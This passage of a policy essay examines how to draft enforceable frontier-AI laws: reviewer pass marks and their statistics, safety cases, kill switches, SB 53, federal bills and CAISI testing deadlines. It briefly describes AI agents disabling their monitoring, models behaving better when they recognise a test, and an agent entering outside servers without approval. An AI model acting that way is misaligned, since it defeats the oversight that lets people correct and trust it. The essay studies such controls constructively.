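| Appoints a "head of human control" and changes nothing else | Arguably complies | Breach | Breach |
| Has reviewers approve 400 actions a day without reading them | Arguably complies | Complies | Fails the trial |
| Lets an agent in an internal test enter another company's servers without approval | Arguable | Arguable, because "high-risk" has no definition | Breach |
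| Has reviewers who catch the planted errors but miss a new kind of deception | Arguable | Complies | Complies |

The full clause would have covered the break-in at Hugging Face, because it applies to internal tests and does not depend on how much harm an agent does. It might not have prevented the break-in, since an agent could find a way around the approval step. But the developer would have to answer for any action with no approval on record, which gives it a reason to secure that step. The clause doesn't cover agents that customers run, because no developer could employ enough people to approve everything those agents do.

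Legislators could also define control as the ability to shut a model down. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) describes a bill in Congress that would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown in certain emergencies. Such a switch is easy to test, but it helps only if somebody notices the problem in time, and it may not work on a copy of the model on someone else's computers.

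### What a 90 per cent pass mark means

A requirement to "catch 90 per cent of planted errors" leaves a lot unspecified, including how to account for chance variation in test results. If an evaluator plants 200 errors and the reviewers catch 185, their measured catch rate is 92.5 per cent, but a different set of 200 errors would probably have given a slightly different result. The 95 per cent confidence interval, roughly the range of true catch rates that fit the result, runs from about 88 to 95 per cent. The reviewers' true catch rate may therefore be below the 90 per cent the law requires.

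A developer would naturally read the pass mark as 180 out of 200. A stricter law could require the lower end of the confidence interval to reach 90 per cent, which takes 189 out of 200. With 600 planted errors, the same strict test takes 555, which is again 92.5 per cent. The table shows how likely reviewers of different ability are to pass:

| Reviewers' true catch rate | 180 of 200 | 189 of 200 | 555 of 600 |
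|---|---|---|---|
| 88%, too low | 23% | Under 1% | Under 1% |
| 92.5%, good enough | 93% | 17% | 54% |
| 95%, good enough | Over 99% | 70% | Over 99% |

The lenient test passes nearly a quarter of the teams that should fail. If a developer could run it three times and report only the best result, a team with a true rate of 88 per cent would pass more than half the time, so the clause requires developers to report every trial. The strict test with 200 errors protects the public but fails most teams that catch 92.5 per cent of errors. A larger sample reduces this problem, so the law must specify the sample size and the level of confidence as well as the pass mark.

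The evaluator should also keep planted errors rare, so that reviewers are no more alert than in their normal work. At one error per 100 actions, a trial with 600 errors covers 60,000 actions, or 1,000 hours of work at a minute each. The developer would have to do nearly all of that reviewing anyway. The main extra work is inventing 600 realistic errors and making sure that a planted action never runs, even if a reviewer approves it.

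An overall pass mark can still hide a serious weakness. If 45 of the 600 errors involve an agent hiding what it did, reviewers could miss all 45 and still pass. China's test has the same fault with privacy questions. The law could set a separate pass mark for each dangerous kind of error, though each kind would then need its own large sample.

### Evidence instead of an explanation

Explainability is harder to redraft. "Frontier models must be explainable" does not specify what developers must do. If the law required them to publish an explanation of how each model works, a company could produce 80 pages on training methods without addressing whether the model would disable its own monitoring. Developers could not comply with a clause requiring a complete account of a model's workings, because nobody can yet give one. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens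 inside models, wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that the team's tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

For catastrophic risks, the law would do better to demand evidence for specific safety claims. Schuett and colleagues suggest that regulators could require a "safety case" before a developer deploys a new system. This is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough. Suppose a developer claims that its agents will not switch off their monitoring. An outside evaluator gives them 300 opportunities to do so, and they take none. The true rate is then probably below 1 per cent. But if the agents get 10,000 opportunities a year, a rate just under 1 per cent would still mean nearly 100 failures a year. To support a claim of less than one failure in 10,000, the evaluator would need about 30,000 trials without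 a failure.

The law therefore has to set the acceptable failure rate or let a regulator set it. Otherwise the developer can choose a claim that its evidence already supports.

Test results can also mislead, since a model may behave better when it recognises a test. The UK AI Security Institute recently found that frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), the institute has also acknowledged that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work for more powerful systems. A safety case should therefore expire when the developer makes the model substantially more capable.

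A law that accepts only behavioural tests would give developers less reason to understand how their models work, and that understanding might reveal dangers the tests miss. Regulators could also accept findings from an interpretability tool as evidence, once the tool itself has passed a test. For instance, an evaluator could train hidden faults into some copies of a model and measure how many the tool finds. Lenders would still have a duty to explain to applicants why they were refused a loan.

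### Principles first or tests first

Schuett and colleagues would start with a less detailed requirement than the clause on reviewers. They would first require developers to reduce risks "to an acceptable level" and give regulators broad discretion to correct bad practices. They would then add rules as knowledge grows. They assume that a regulator can more easily judge whether a company's safety practices are adequate than write those practices itself. They would also consider stationing some regulators permanently in developers' offices.

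However, they think the law can already specify which categories of information developers must report. They also accept that more rules might be preferable where adequate safety measures exist, where people outside the companies can improve those measures as well as the companies can, or where legal certainty is a main goal. American nuclear regulation moved in the opposite direction, from concrete rules to a more principle-based approach.

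Legislators may do better to choose between precise rules and safety cases separately for each duty. They know enough to write precise rules on logs, reporting deadlines and who may approve an agent's actions. But they don't know what level of loss-of-control risk is acceptable or how to measure it well, so for that risk it makes more sense to require a safety case that a regulator can reject.

California's approach also starts with the companies' knowledge. Its motto, "trust but verify", comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which the governor requested. In the Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, Ziosi and a dozen co-authors describe an "evidence dilemma" in which acting too early may entrench bad policy, but waiting may leave the public exposed. They see SB 53 as a way to collect evidence for better laws. How well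 this works depends largely on early decisions about which companies to cover, how detailed frameworks must be and how officials sort incident reports. They also want stronger outside evaluation and fuller reporting of serious incidents.

The evidence argument is sound, but California would learn little from vague frameworks. Officials could partly address this without a new statute, for example by publishing a template for all developers to report their thresholds, test results and reasons in the same format. This would at least make omissions visible.

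Advocates of outside testing want to go further. Americans for Responsible Innovation quotes Governor Gavin Newsom as saying that SB 53 "does a little, not enough". On 18 November 2026, Newsom recommended baseline safety standards, independent testing throughout a model's training, development and deployment, and a state power to shut down dangerous models in an emergency, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised to move quickly on legislation in January.

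These are still recommendations. California passed two laws on auditors in 2026, but as Moses (2026) points out in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, neither requires a developer to be audited. One creates a voluntary scheme for approved verifiers, with criteria due in May 2027, and the other starts a register of AI auditors in 2029. Illinois remains ahead on this point because it will require audits from 2028.

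Members of Congress have their own plans:

- A House draft would require audits of leading developers twice a year and freeze state laws on AI development for three years, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).
- A Senate draft would create a duty of care and let the federal government block unsafe models, while also overriding state AI laws, as reported by Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.
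- Senator Maria Cantwell has proposed a framework with a federal role in testing, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026).

A duty of care alone would repeat Colorado's difficulty with "reasonable care". A power to block models is much stronger, but officials would need a test for when to use it.

### A test that lapses when the evaluator is late

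In June 2026, OpenAI proposed requiring the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, to evaluate the most capable models before release. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), an analysis for the Institute for Security and Technology, identifies two weaknesses in the proposal. CAISI could recommend changes but not block a release, and if it missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty.

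Suppose the deadline is 60 days and CAISI can finish two evaluations in that time. If five developers submit models in the same week, CAISI tests two, and the other three can go on sale untested after the deadline. The rule would so protect the public least when the most new models arrive. Developers would also have little reason to support a larger budget for CAISI.

Khan suggests either funding CAISI to keep up or replacing automatic permission with a limited extension. An extension is the safer default, but it could let a slow agency delay a harmless model. In the example, the fifth developer would wait 180 days. A statute could allow one 60-day extension, during which the developer may offer the model only to a small group of vetted users, as Anthropic chose to do with Mythos. If CAISI missed that deadline as well, the statute could require a senior official to decide publicly whether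 to permit a full release.

Even if testing were done on time, the developer would still decide whether to deploy the model. Under OpenAI's plan, the developer would publish CAISI's findings and its own response, and could later be liable for severe harm. Khan considers this workable for most risks but not for catastrophes, which neither disclosure nor a lawsuit can undo. Anthropic has proposed a stricter system modelled on aviation, in which the government could block or reverse the deployment of models that fail testing. Khan also sees value in not letting a single government censor decide what a company can offer its customers. Legislators could limit the risk of censorship by listing the failures that justify a block and guaranteeing a fast appeal.

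### Keeping a precise duty useful

Opponents of precise rules object that they become outdated quickly, that developers will train models just to pass the required tests, and that regulators lack the expertise to write or enforce the rules. Each objection has some merit, but drafters can address all three.

A statute is easier to keep current if it fixes the aim, the companies it covers and the penalties, and lets an agency change the technical details. Bommasani and colleagues recommend that governments be able to replace a measure as well as adjust its value. For example, if developers learned to build equally dangerous models with a tenth of the computing power, an agency could lower the threshold or switch to a measure of what models can do. Khan notes that binding rules in the United States normally require public consultation and published reasons, which slows updates but makes quiet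 lobbying harder. The main weakness of delegation is that an agency can also narrow the law, as New York City's did. To guard against this, legislators could let the agency revise the measure or its threshold but not exempt companies.

Agencies often finish the details of a law late, so a statute should include a default rule that applies until they do. Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents in 2022, and Khan reports that four years later a reportable incident still had no settled definition. A frontier AI law could provide that, until the regulator defines a critical safety incident, developers must report every case in which a model enters an outside system without permission. This rule would be crude and produce some trivial reports, but it should still be fairly strict, because companies that find it burdensome will want the regulator to finish the proper definition. A lenient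 default would give them a reason to delay it.

To stop developers from training to the test, the evaluator can publish the pass mark and the types of error but keep the actual tasks secret. Developers that fail would then have some idea why, unlike the company in Hangzhou that failed its audit without learning the reason. But secrecy makes a faulty test hard to challenge, and the developer's computers may record the tasks during the trial. The evaluator could hand over the tasks afterwards so that the developer can appeal, then write new ones for the next trial, which takes skilled people and money every time. A developer can also train its models on the published types of error. This is welcome if the models become safer in general, but harmful if they only learn to look safe in trials.

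The shortage of expertise matters less when the law covers so few companies. Khan counts roughly five frontier developers in the United States and argues that government assessors could be quicker to set up than a private auditing industry, and more independent. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits Britain's AI Security Institute with attracting top technical staff despite paying less than the private sector. However, the institute has no legal power to make companies share their models, so its experts depend on developers to share them voluntarily.

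Where the law relies on private auditors, the regulator should choose them and the developer should only pay for them. In September 2026, more than 200 researchers and evaluators signed a letter calling for standards for independent evaluators (Johnson, 2026, *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*). Rotating auditors regularly would also help, but the field is small and people with the right skills move between its organisations. Of the contributors to the Carnegie report, one has since joined Anthropic, another has joined the Californian office that receives incident reports, and an adviser has joined OpenAI. Strict bans on such moves would reduce conflicts of interest but leave even fewer people to do the work.

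Auditors also need to be able to report directly to the regulator. Byrne told the prime minister that Anthropic had recently redacted much of the evidence an evaluator published about how the company uses AI to keep AI safe. Some redactions protect legitimate secrets, but a developer that controls them can also remove the most damaging findings. Khan proposes that the regulator receive a confidential, unredacted version, which it would then have to protect from thieves and foreign governments.

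All of this costs money every year. Khan estimates that the House draft implies about $100 million annually for CAISI. A levy on the developers covered could pay for it. If their combined revenue were $100 billion, the levy would need to be 0.1 per cent of revenue. A levy protects the regulator from annual budget cuts, but it makes the regulator depend on the companies it supervises, especially if one of them pays most of the total. The statute should therefore fix the rate, so that a company cannot bargain over it after a bad inspection.

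Khan warns that Congress could preempt state laws before the federal tests exist, leaving developers subject to neither. A federal statute could avoid this by keeping each state duty in force until the federal regulator has issued the corresponding test and completed its first evaluations. Developers would temporarily face overlapping rules, which would give them a good reason to help the regulator finish on time.
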